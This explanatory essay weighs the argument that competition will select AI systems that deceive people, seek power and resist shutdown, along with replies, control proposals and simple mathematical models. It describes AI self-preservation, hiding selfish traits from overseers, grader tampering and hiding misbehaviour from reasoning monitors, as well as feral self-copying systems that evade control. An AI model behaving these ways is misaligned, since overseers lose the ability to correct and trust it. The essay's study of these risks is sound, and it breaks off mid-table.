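Unlike a worm, a useful AI system may spread because people pay for more copies of it, even if it has traits they dislike. The best-known argument that such traits would weaken human control is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He argues that companies and governments will compete to use the most effective AI systems, and that the systems they copy most will tend to deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown.

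### Hendrycks's two steps

The first step in the argument is that natural selection may come to dominate AI development. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the three usual conditions for evolution (variation, inheritance and differences in success), which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Developers already produce many different AI systems, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that few people use. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something if its developers reuse an earlier design, dataset or training environment.

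These conditions are easy to meet, so he focuses on how strong selection would be. He expects it to be strong if AI systems adapt quickly, there are many different ones, and companies or countries compete intensely.

The second step is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A lion that cared for every cub would have fewer of his own. Like Dawkins, Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, regardless of motive.

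He uses "selfish" so broadly that it covers an AI system that takes over someone's job. By that standard, a power loom was also selfish, even though it did what factory owners bought it to do. Job losses can be a serious harm, but they don't show that people have lost control of the machine. The traits that matter for human control are those that make a system harder to stop, instruct or contain.

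### Companies and armies as the environment

Hendrycks tells a fictional story about how competition might select among AI systems. A company's AI system has written advertisements from detailed instructions for a year without trouble, so the company starts asking it only for a new campaign based on past successes. As tasks become more open-ended, companies also give their systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A rival that pays people to check every decision falls behind.

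In the same story, some companies tell their systems not to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. A system with the weaker rule can do everything a law-abiding one can, and can also commit profitable crimes that nobody is likely to discover. It may rarely commit them, but it will perform slightly better on average.

In his starker, hypothetical military example, commanders believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them. But they are certain to lose the war if only the enemy gives its weapons more autonomy. They may rationally accept the risk, and the enemy faces the same choice. If both sides take the risk and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and neither side has gained an advantage.

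Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI harder to understand. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers later switched to deep learning, in which a system learns from data or practice, because it performed better and could do more. Nobody wanted the resulting loss of transparency. Deep learning is a real example of a successful design that made one kind of control harder, but it also made another kind easier, since anyone can give a language model instructions in ordinary English.

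### The traits he expects

It helps a system spread if people find it useful, even if it only seems useful. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people judge to be right. If those people are mistaken, the training rewards a model for agreeing with them.

Hendrycks also expects self-preserving behaviour. People are less likely to switch off a system that many daily operations depend on than one that is easy to remove, so systems people depend on last longer. Power-seeking could also help a system survive, because a system with more money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep using it. And people may protect systems that they have grown fond of or that plead not to be turned off.

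Some of the traits on his list involve no resistance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the evolutionary argument, counts it as selfish when an AI system helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. The developers get the better system they asked for but understand less about how it works.

### Why cooperation might fail

Evolution also produces cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, feed group members that failed to find blood that night. Hendrycks argues that the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour would not protect people from AI systems much more capable than humans.

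Animals may help others that are likely to return the favour, or help to gain a good reputation. Either kind of help benefits the helper only if the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks very capable AI systems would get little from people, and he points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens.

Animals also help their relatives. In the standard rule, selection favours helping when

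*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is how closely related the two are, *b* is the benefit to the one that gets help, and *c* is the cost to the helper. Between a person and an AI system *r* is about zero, so no benefit is large enough. Two exact copies of a model have an *r* of 1, so selection would favour one helping the other whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. Hendrycks therefore expects kinship to unite AI systems with one another and leave people out. He says much the same about competition between groups, because a group made up only of AI systems would beat a mixed one if its human members contributed nothing.

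More intelligent systems might also be more moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. Even if each condition independently had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of all three being met would be only about a third.

The argument about returning favours is weaker when applied to the present. People pay for the computers and decide which systems to run on them, so they have a great deal to offer any system that serves them well. Selfish traits would have to spread while this was still true, unless people had already given up control of copying for some other reason.

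### The remedies he proposes

Hendrycks recommends using several imperfect safeguards together, so that one may catch what another misses. Developers could give AI systems goals that balance several moral views. They could also add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions. Other tools could let people inspect the inner workings of models. He also suggests that AI systems could cooperate to stop any one of them from seizing power, though he admits that they might collude against people instead.

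He thinks tests alone will not be enough. Volkswagen installed software that cut its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. Regulators ended up rewarding cars for passing the test rather than for being clean, as they had intended. An AI system that could recognise a test might do the same as Volkswagen's cars.

His other proposals address competition itself. He calls for regulation before a disaster occurs and for international cooperation to remove the pressure to cut corners. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems spread.

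### How Darwinian is AI development?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions. But those conditions are a bare minimum, and Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's conclusion depends on a much more specific kind of evolution.

To show the difference, Boudry and Friederich use an idea from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith imagines a "Darwinian space" in which each axis measures one property of a population, such as how accurately its members reproduce. Clear cases of Darwinian evolution, which he calls paradigm cases, lie together in one region of this space, and marginal cases lie further away. Boudry and Friederich count most computer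 viruses as marginal because nothing makes them vary. They also count empires as marginal, since empires grow at one another's expense but have no clear offspring.

| Dimension | Paradigm Darwinian evolution | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Nearly perfect, so new variants come mainly from developers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
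| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | From many sources, because developers borrow from rivals |
| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Its traits, but also price, marketing and what is already installed |
| Source of variation | Changes made without foresight | Engineers who partly understand the effects |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

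Most of these placements follow Boudry and Friederich. One of Hendrycks's own examples illustrates the row on reasons for success. The browser Internet Explorer had an advantage regardless of its quality because Microsoft stopped users from removing it and some websites required it.

A process can be far from the paradigm cases and still cause trouble. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less effect when developers share improvements freely, because it no longer has separate family lines to act on. But bacteria often pass genes to unrelated bacteria, and they still evolve. Sharing could even help a harmful trait spread, since developers who copied a successful design would also copy its faults. The objection therefore depends mostly on the last row of the table, guidance by intelligent agents, which Boudry and Friederich themselves call the most important difference.

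### What breeding did to dogs

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with the domestication of animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

Dogs vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, so they meet Lewontin's conditions too. But owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least don't let it breed. Because breeders wanted tamer animals, many breeds became meek and obedient even though the competition to reproduce was severe.

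Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". They say he uses the broad one, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems undergo selection, but then predicts selfishness from wild animals, which evolved without anyone choosing which ones would reproduce. They agree that such blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures but deny that AI development is an example of it.

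Hendrycks had anticipated the distinction and rejected it in an appendix. He argues that people often can't choose the AI systems they would ideally want, because they have to stay competitive. In his view, nearly all commercial AI development therefore counts as natural selection.

Dog breeding is a counterexample to the general claim that selection makes things selfish, but it isn't evidence of what AI buyers will select for. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. So the disagreement is about whether the people who choose AI systems will reward traits that weaken their own control.

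In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a summary of the reply, Boudry adds that domestication never fully removed what earlier evolution had built. Dogs still bite, and cattle struggle if people hurt them. AI systems have no wild ancestors, which might make them easier to tame. But Boudry says in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that language models produce deceptive text partly because they learned from human writing, with all its faults. Developers who train models on it may therefore still have to remove some results of human evolution.

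### Planes, reactors and competition between countries

Older technologies suggest that competition doesn't force buyers to accept dangerous products. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements and helped to bankrupt the airline Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early fears that competing operators would lower their standards.

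Hendrycks also cites aviation, but as a model for regulation. US authorities approve new aircraft designs before they enter service, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. He notes that aviation rules were a response to fatal accidents, and he wants AI rules in place before such accidents happen.

These examples show that competition doesn't always make products more dangerous, but they involve harms that are hard to hide. Plane crashes make the news, investigators look for the cause, and passengers can choose another airline. The public might never hear about a gradual loss of control over an AI office assistant.

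On competition between countries, Boudry argues that no government wants weapons that turn on it. That is true, even of the commanders in Hendrycks's example, but they accept some risk of it because they fear defeat more.

### A company choosing between two assistants

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks for offering no formal model. Even simple arithmetic helps show where the two sides differ. Suppose companies can choose between two equally capable AI assistants. The compliant one keeps its notes in standard files, so a replacement could take over within a day. The other keeps notes that only it can use and gradually takes on tasks that none of the staff know how to do.

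A company that understood this would probably buy the compliant assistant, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But once companies have bought both kinds, they will replace the compliant kind more often, as Hendrycks would expect.

In an invented market, 20% of the companies with the compliant assistant reconsider their choice each year. Only 5% of those with the other do, because switching is so much trouble. Of all the companies that reconsider, a share *p* choose the compliant assistant. The market settles when equal numbers move in each direction, which happens when

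hard-to-replace users / compliant users = 0.20(1 − *p*) / 0.05*p*

| Companies that choose the compliant assistant when they reconsider | Final market share of the hard-to-replace one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 17% |

Even if 70% of the companies that reconsider prefer the compliant assistant, the other assistant ends up with most of the market. Buyers can prevent this by having a strong enough preference for the compliant assistant, or by insisting on standard files so that both assistants are equally easy to replace. If 20% of each assistant's customers then reconsider, and 70% of those still choose the compliant assistant, the other assistant's share falls to 30%.

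New customers would also help the compliant assistant, because they aren't tied to either product. Being hard to remove doesn't protect a product forever. Users couldn't remove Internet Explorer, but they stopped using it when other browsers worked better, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.

These market shares would amount to evolution only if developers also carried the trait into later versions, perhaps because they build on whatever sells best or because rivals imitate it. They might do so on purpose, since customers who can't easily leave are profitable. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. The harm in such cases is real, but it comes from people pursuing a profit.

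If the developer deliberately made the assistant hard to replace, people haven't lost control of the technology as a whole. The buyer can no longer easily switch assistants, but the developer still decides which assistant to copy and could change the design at any time. This reasoning wouldn't apply if the assistant had picked up the habits that make it hard to replace during training, without the developer noticing.

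### When the buyer cannot see the trait

In that case, people would choose every assistant that spread, yet nobody would have chosen the trait that helped it spread. It is unclear whether this should count as breeding or as natural selection. Darwin described an intermediate category, "unconscious" selection, in which breeders keep the animals they like best and the breed changes without anyone planning it. He distinguished this from "methodical" selection, in which breeders set out to change the breed.

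The same choice can be breeding for one trait and natural selection for another. A company that buys an AI assistant because it writes good reports is breeding for good reports. If the assistant also makes itself hard to replace, and so stays in use longer, the company's decisions also favour that trait. But this works like natural selection, because the company doesn't know it is favouring the trait.

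Boudry and Friederich consider the related worry that selection becomes blind when engineers don't understand how a model works. They reply that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. The breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato plants turned poisonous, but it wasn't blind in the way that favours selfishness.

This is a good answer about hidden causes, since breeders didn't need genetics to notice that a potato made people ill or that a dog bit them. But it doesn't deal with hidden effects. If a breeder can't tell which dogs will bite until all of them are living with families, not knowing how the dogs will behave matters far more than not knowing their genes.

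Boudry argues that having many independent buyers makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way, just as thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs in many directions. That is plausible for traits that suit some jobs and not others. But being hard to replace would help an assistant stay in use at a bank, a hospital or a school. If none of these buyers can see the trait, their different tastes will do little to stop it.

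Buyers can detect some hidden traits. Before signing a long contract, a company could replace its AI assistant for a week and see which tasks stopped. It could then deliberately avoid assistants that make it dependent on them, as a breeder selects against animals that bite.

### Power-seeking without evolution

Many people expect advanced AI to seek power for a reason unrelated to selection. They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources, so a capable system might protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with the remark, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Researchers call the idea instrumental convergence.

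This argument could apply to a single system with no copies, rivals or earlier generations. The evolutionary argument applies only to a population in which some variants spread more than others, but none of them has to plan. For example, an assistant could be hard to replace simply because of how it stores its notes. Hendrycks also points out that seeking power can reduce fitness, as when an agent hoards resources it could have used to make offspring.

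Evidence for one argument is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. A model that resists shutdown in a single test may be planning ahead to finish its task. To show that selection favoured the resistance, researchers would have to find that models with this trait left more copies because of it.

Both arguments bear on deception. An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish traits until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the objection is circular. But if instrumental convergence is right, a system with any long-term goal might hide its intentions to keep people from changing that goal, even if it had no earlier history of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich leave this possibility out of their paper because natural selection would not be the cause.

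Boudry considers instrumental convergence weak and speculative. He points out that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs are now far better than any human player but no harder to control. This shows that skill at one task doesn't bring a desire for power. The example is weaker evidence about a system that acts in the wider world, since Boudry and Friederich themselves note that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it.

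Boudry also denies that the deceptive behaviour of current models is a sign of Darwinian evolution. He thinks it mostly reflects their tendency to continue whatever story they are given, and he notes that companies retrain models when they find deception. This retraining selects against deception, but only where companies detect it.

### AI systems that go feral

Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's argument. They would expect selfish and dominant AI systems to evolve, but only if the systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Domesticated animals similarly go feral when they escape and breed without human control. Such AI systems might resist any attempt to reprogram them or switch them off. The competition could start by accident, or someone could set it up on purpose.

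They add that highly intelligent feral systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would no longer be blind. This would make the process less Darwinian but would not give people more control over it.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), Boudry answered the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Boudry still thinks current AI development is fully domesticated, but he now finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through an accident or malice. He expects them to be very hard to eliminate, because every incomplete attempt would spare the ones best at escaping, and he thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI agents.

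Boudry doesn't expect a catastrophe even then. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and security experts have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good. He expects a similar arms race, in which people use well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones. He thinks a feral system would threaten human survival only if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, which he considers very unlikely.

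But feral AI systems, unlike most malware, might produce their own variants. Even in an arms race that nobody lost, people would no longer be able to decide whether those particular systems kept copying themselves.

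## What human control of copying can and cannot do

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whom Boudry was answering, published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, describes two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and decide which systems to copy. In an ecosystem scenario, the systems that spread best in an open environment prevail, and human control erodes.

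This is close to Boudry's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Both sides agree that the ecosystem scenario would be dangerous, but they disagree about how secure the breeders' control is. The fourth premise, that people will not or cannot keep control of copying, depends on that.

### How far current AI is from an ecosystem

Most of the paper's examples from current AI research are cases of breeding. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several, including Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which repeatedly vary a prompt and keep the versions that work best. Another, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning.

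Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some newer systems are gradually becoming more like an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite an agent's code, tests the new version and may later use it as a parent. Boudry replies, correctly, that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. But those tests measure only coding, and anything they don't measure can drift, as the story did in Hintze's experiment.

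According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper also concedes that people still maintain the machines AI runs on, that developers keep self-improving systems in closed test environments, and that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe. The paper nevertheless argues that there are early signs of a "major transition". Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith used this term for rare reorganisations of life, such as the step from single cells to many-celled organisms.

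The biologist Rob Brooks doubts that the signs yet show a major evolutionary transition. In his Open Forum commentary *The evolution of AI* (2026), he counts only seven or eight earlier ones in nearly four billion years. AI systems are becoming more complex and starting to work in teams, but he points out that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. Whether AI counts as a major transition matters little for human control, since people have lost control of many invasive plants and animals without one.

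### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders kept control of plants and animals because they selected for traits that did not affect their ability to decide which ones bred. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, does not make them better at opening gates. Selecting for tameness made control easier. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which the paper describes as "closing the very gap that enables human control". *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that more intelligent systems would be better able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

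The "more likely" claim needs its own argument, because a system can become more able without becoming more inclined to resist control. The chess programs in Boudry's example became far stronger but no harder to control. But greater ability does make a breeder's mistakes more harmful. If a farmer misjudges a bull's temperament, the damage stays local. A developer who misjudges a system that can write software and persuade people may not be able to limit the damage so easily.

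Developers might also fail to notice the mistake. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in every million tasks. A developer who tries it on 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Dog breeders can't foresee every bite either, but a single dog encounters far fewer people than a widely used AI system does.

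The same reply describes how a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem. A system that deceives people gains influence over them, which could help it gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inherited variation. The reply cites recent tests of self-copying as evidence that this last step is becoming possible. However, the route also requires the system to deceive its operators for long enough to copy itself unnoticed, and success in a self-copying test does not show that it can.

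### A simple virus and a cleverer host

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI could become dangerous without matching human intelligence. Their example is the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of letting robots evolve, similarly suggested that animal-level intelligence could be enough for robots to do serious harm, and that many simple robots might together manage tasks that none could do alone, as ants and wasps do.

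Rabies shows that a replicator can steer a host much cleverer than itself. But the virus acquired its effects on behaviour over a very long history of unsupervised copying, and controlling AI reproduction is meant to prevent that kind of copying. Being cleverer than a replicator doesn't protect a host from infection, but it helps a great deal in working out how to respond. Humans, for example, vaccinate dogs against rabies and treat people who have been bitten.

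The paper suggests that people have similar weak points, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for affection, which language models can already exploit. It asks "who was controlling whom" when farmers bred sugar beet to contain more sugar. Boudry answers that one might as well say poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. He thinks the farmers were simply breeding what people wanted.

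Boudry's answer rebuts the claim that farmers cannot control sugar beet, because they could stop planting it tomorrow, but it is a weaker reply to the claim that they won't use that control. If people are too fond of a product to give it up, their power over its reproduction makes little difference. An AI companion could spread in the same way, because customers who are free to cancel might never do so.

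### Antibiotics and imperfect control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that trying to control AI systems that can evolve will favour the systems best at evading control, unless the control is "100% efficient". Antibiotics affect bacteria in the same way, killing the most susceptible first and leaving the more resistant ones to multiply. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research draws a similar comparison with pests and pesticides.

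This is a real danger, but imperfect control can still wipe out a population if it holds copies to an average of fewer than one successor each and eliminates them all before a resistant variant appears. The smallpox campaign, for example, eradicated the disease without vaccinating everyone.

Whether a resistant variant appears before a controlled population dies out depends on how many more copies are made and how often a new copy is resistant. Suppose that 1,000 unauthorised copies of a program are running, that control reduces each to 0.5 successors on average, and that one new copy in 10,000 is a variant the control does not stop. The ordinary copies will produce about 1,000 more before they die out (500, then 250, and so on), so the chance that at least one is resistant is about 10%.

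If the control is weaker and each copy leaves 0.9 successors on average, the population still dies out, but only after producing about 9,000 more copies, which gives a 59% chance of a resistant variant. If 100,000 copies are already running when the stronger control begins, a resistant variant is almost certain. The antibiotic comparison therefore supports acting early and firmly more than it supports the view that any imperfect control must fail.

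Using several controls at once is a partial answer to resistance. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that survives one will probably be killed by another. If two controls each failed to stop one new copy in 10,000, and their failures were unrelated, only one copy in 100 million would get past both. Two controls that rely on the same test of behaviour would give much less protection, because they would tend to miss the same copies.

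### Complete control and public weights

*Evolvable AI* draws the stricter conclusion that the reproduction of AI systems should stay under centralised human control that is, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". Its more specific proposals include requiring human approval before an AI system deploys itself or runs on a machine of its own. It also proposes treating variants of a model as genetic material, which would mean reviewing each adapter (a small file that modifies a model) and each merger of several models, and recording where they came from. Licences, audits and staged releases would support these rules.

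A company could come close to complete control over copying for a model that it keeps on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, a rule that requires approval for copying restrains only people who choose to follow it, so complete control in the literal sense is already impossible for any model whose weights are public.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same point when they criticise Boudry and Friederich. With public weights, copying and altering a model takes few resources, and users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions last. They say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that a thousand breeders are still breeders. Both can be right, since people who each control their own copying may not control how the whole population of models develops.

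Some control remains after a model is published, because a file does nothing until someone runs it. Large models need costly processors, which many users rent from data centres. Governments could require data centre operators to refuse to rent machines to any AI system acting without a responsible person. That would do little about small models, which run on ordinary computers. Governments and developers can also still decide whether to publish the next model, which may matter more than the last one if abilities keep growing.

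Central control would also have drawbacks. Brooks remarks that tame AI would serve humanity, "or, at least, whoever owns the machine". An authority that approved every copy would hold great power over everyone else's technology, and if it selected for the wrong trait, every approved copy would carry the mistake. Rival governments would also have to trust it.

Müller and colleagues defend strong measures in their reply to Boudry by citing the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. But because the principle refers to "cost-effective" measures,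 it supports inexpensive precautions such as banning unsupervised self-copying much more clearly than it supports placing all AI under one authority.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to make the demand more practical. They object that regulators can't enforce a distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they can measure it. They would have regulators check an AI system for five properties:

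- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next.
- Something alters them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Something selects among the results, such as a benchmark or sales.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

Developers of powerful agents would keep records of each agent's descent and would have to be able to revoke any variant. No agent could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

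These rules don't restrict most AI, so they are less burdensome than complete control. They also cover agents whose prompts and notes change while their weights stay fixed. However, Rana and Singh give no numerical limits for the properties, and an ordinary office assistant with a memory and a browser already has all but the first to some degree. Revoking a variant also works only on machines whose operators check whether it is still valid.

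### Cowen's request for a model

The antibiotic and dog comparisons suggest opposite outcomes, and neither is enough to determine how AI systems would evolve under partial human control. The economist Tyler Cowen criticised Hendrycks in the Marginal Revolution post for lacking a formal model. Cowen wanted a model which assumed that people would copy and recommend the AI systems that pleased them, at least in the early days. It would also assume that people could set terms for AI systems, as employers do in contracts with staff, and stop investing in those that shirked.

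Two papers from 2026 offer formal models. They address different parts of his request because one assumes that people fully control copying and the other assumes that they have only some influence over it.

### When AI systems design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models an extreme breeder scenario. AI systems design the next generation, and humans decide how much computing power each design receives. Harris represents this as a tree of programs that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier design. The population changes according to

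yₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ *f*ₘ yₘ(*t*)

yₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, and *f*ₘ is its fitness, meaning the resources humans give to its descendants. Qₙₘ is the chance that *m* designs program *n* as its successor. The amount of *n* in the next generation is the sum of the contributions from all its possible parents. Humans set every *f* but don't control Q, because they can refuse to run a design but can't choose what the AI system will propose.

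Harris shows that average fitness can fall under such a regime, even towards zero, if each program designs a worse one. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that selection raises average fitness when offspring do not mutate, but a program designed by another program may have almost nothing in common with its parent.

Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After the first generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After ten generations, A's line is still at 3, while B's has reached 1 × 2⁹, or 512. People who choose programs by present performance may therefore favour a line whose later members they would not have chosen.

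Harris finds that fitness does approach the highest reachable value under two further conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only produces copies like itself. Locking preserves each success even if the program's other offspring are worse. The locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. Exact copies also took over some of Hintze's populations, but they stopped improvement early, whereas Harris's model keeps producing new designs until the best reachable ones prevail.

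High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right thing. Suppose that human judges score a program by adding its real ability to any credit it gains by deceiving them. A program with an ability of 9 and no deception scores 9, while one with an ability of 8 and 3 points from deception scores 11. A program high in both ability and deception scores best, so selection favours both, and deception spreads even though humans control every act of copying.

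Harris suggests basing reproduction on an objective measure, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human opinion. This would remove the reward for flattering a judge. But an objective test covers only what it measures. He also shows that if a single very bad program could cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome might be terrible even when almost every program is close to the best possible.

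The model assumes that AI systems do not communicate and can't change how they design successors in response to one another or to what people do. It also adds up the benefits of separate programs as if they never interacted. Most importantly, it assumes that humans control the computers, so it can't show whether they would keep that control. It contributes to the fourth premise by showing that keeping control of copying may not be enough.

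### When AI systems depend on human help

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to maintain them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests that idea with a model in which AI systems mostly finance their own reproduction. An "aligned" system uses part of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a "self-directed" one uses them all to copy itself. Aligned systems therefore have less left for copying, and alignment can last only if they get something back that self-directed ones do not.

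A healthier or richer human population would benefit self-directed systems as much as aligned ones, so aligned systems gain an advantage only if people treat the two differently. Lo and Zhao consider rewarding aligned systems in normal times, or helping them recover after a failure that hits every copy of a model at once, such as a fault in shared weights or a shortage of power.

If people offer only help with recovery, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

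*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation.
- *c* is the share of its resources that an aligned system gives up.
- *s* is people's accuracy in telling the two kinds apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.
- *a* is the AI systems' own capacity to recover, as a fraction of what human help can achieve.

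Alignment slows growth in generations without a failure, but a line of systems with no aligned members could disappear at the first failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a failure happens once in 50 generations (*p* = 0.02) and that alignment uses a tenth of a system's resources (*c* = 0.1).

| Human accuracy (*s*) | AI's own capacity to recover (*a*) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
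| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Even when people judge perfectly which systems are aligned, only 20% of behaviour is aligned, because failures are too rare to justify much preparation for them. If people's accuracy falls below about 86%, too much of their help goes to self-directed systems and alignment disappears. It also disappears once AI systems can do about a fifth as much as people to restore themselves. Butler's hope therefore depends on machines continuing to need people's help and on people recognising which machines are aligned.

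Rewards in normal times are much more effective. Selection favours full alignment if

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

where *B* is the reward as a share of a system's normal output. With an accuracy of 90% and the same cost of a tenth, a reward of 12.5% is enough. This supports Cowen's first point, since customers who keep paying for systems that serve them well are providing such a reward all the time. It also shows what he took for granted, which is that customers can tell which systems those are.

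Lo and Zhao then ask whether people would keep distinguishing aligned AI systems from misaligned ones. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits from having more aligned systems, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. If many people stop, AI systems gain less from being aligned, and the remaining checkers benefit less from checking. This could make the fourth premise true without any AI system escaping. A growing number of AI systems could also spread a limited amount of human help too thinly to matter.

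In Lo and Zhao's model, humans can die out even while selection favours some aligned behaviour. Aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink, and both effects increase as AI systems become more numerous. But if AI systems cannot recover from failures by themselves, a shrinking human population makes their numbers fall too, and under the model's assumptions they never eliminate humans completely.

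These conclusions depend heavily on the model's definitions. The model assumes that self-directed systems harm people, so it can't show that they would. It measures human welfare by population growth, which is a poor measure of who is in control. Nobody has measured the accuracy, cost or recovery rates for real AI systems. Lo and Zhao note that counting generations differently would change the 20% ceiling. The useful results are the directions in which the numbers move and the finding that dependence on humans protects humans only under certain conditions.

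### When a penalty rewards appearances

People can also penalise systems they judge to be self-directed, for example by refusing to deploy them. Lo and Zhao find that this favours genuine alignment only within limits. A weak penalty leaves self-direction advantageous. If people judge imperfectly, a very strong penalty may favour systems that only appear aligned or that avoid the control.

They cite two cases of similar behaviour. When researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong training pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, much of the activity of about 1,200 AI agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The second case suggests a limit to Harris's remedy, because an objective measure helps only if the systems it measures can't interfere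 with it. Neither case shows evolution, since nobody has shown that these behaviours led to more copies.

A simplified example, not taken from Lo and Zhao, shows how a penalty can go wrong. Aligned systems multiply by 1.10 each round and openly self-directed ones by 1.20. The operator removes a fixed share of the self-directed systems every round. The self-directed systems lose their advantage once that share exceeds 8.3% (1 − 1.10/1.20). With 10% removed, they multiply by 1.08, and the aligned systems gradually take over the population.

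Now suppose a third type is self-directed but appears aligned. Each round, it grows by a factor of 1.15, because keeping up the appearance slows it down, and the operator detects and removes only 1% of it.

| Type | Growth before removal | Share removed | Growth after removal |
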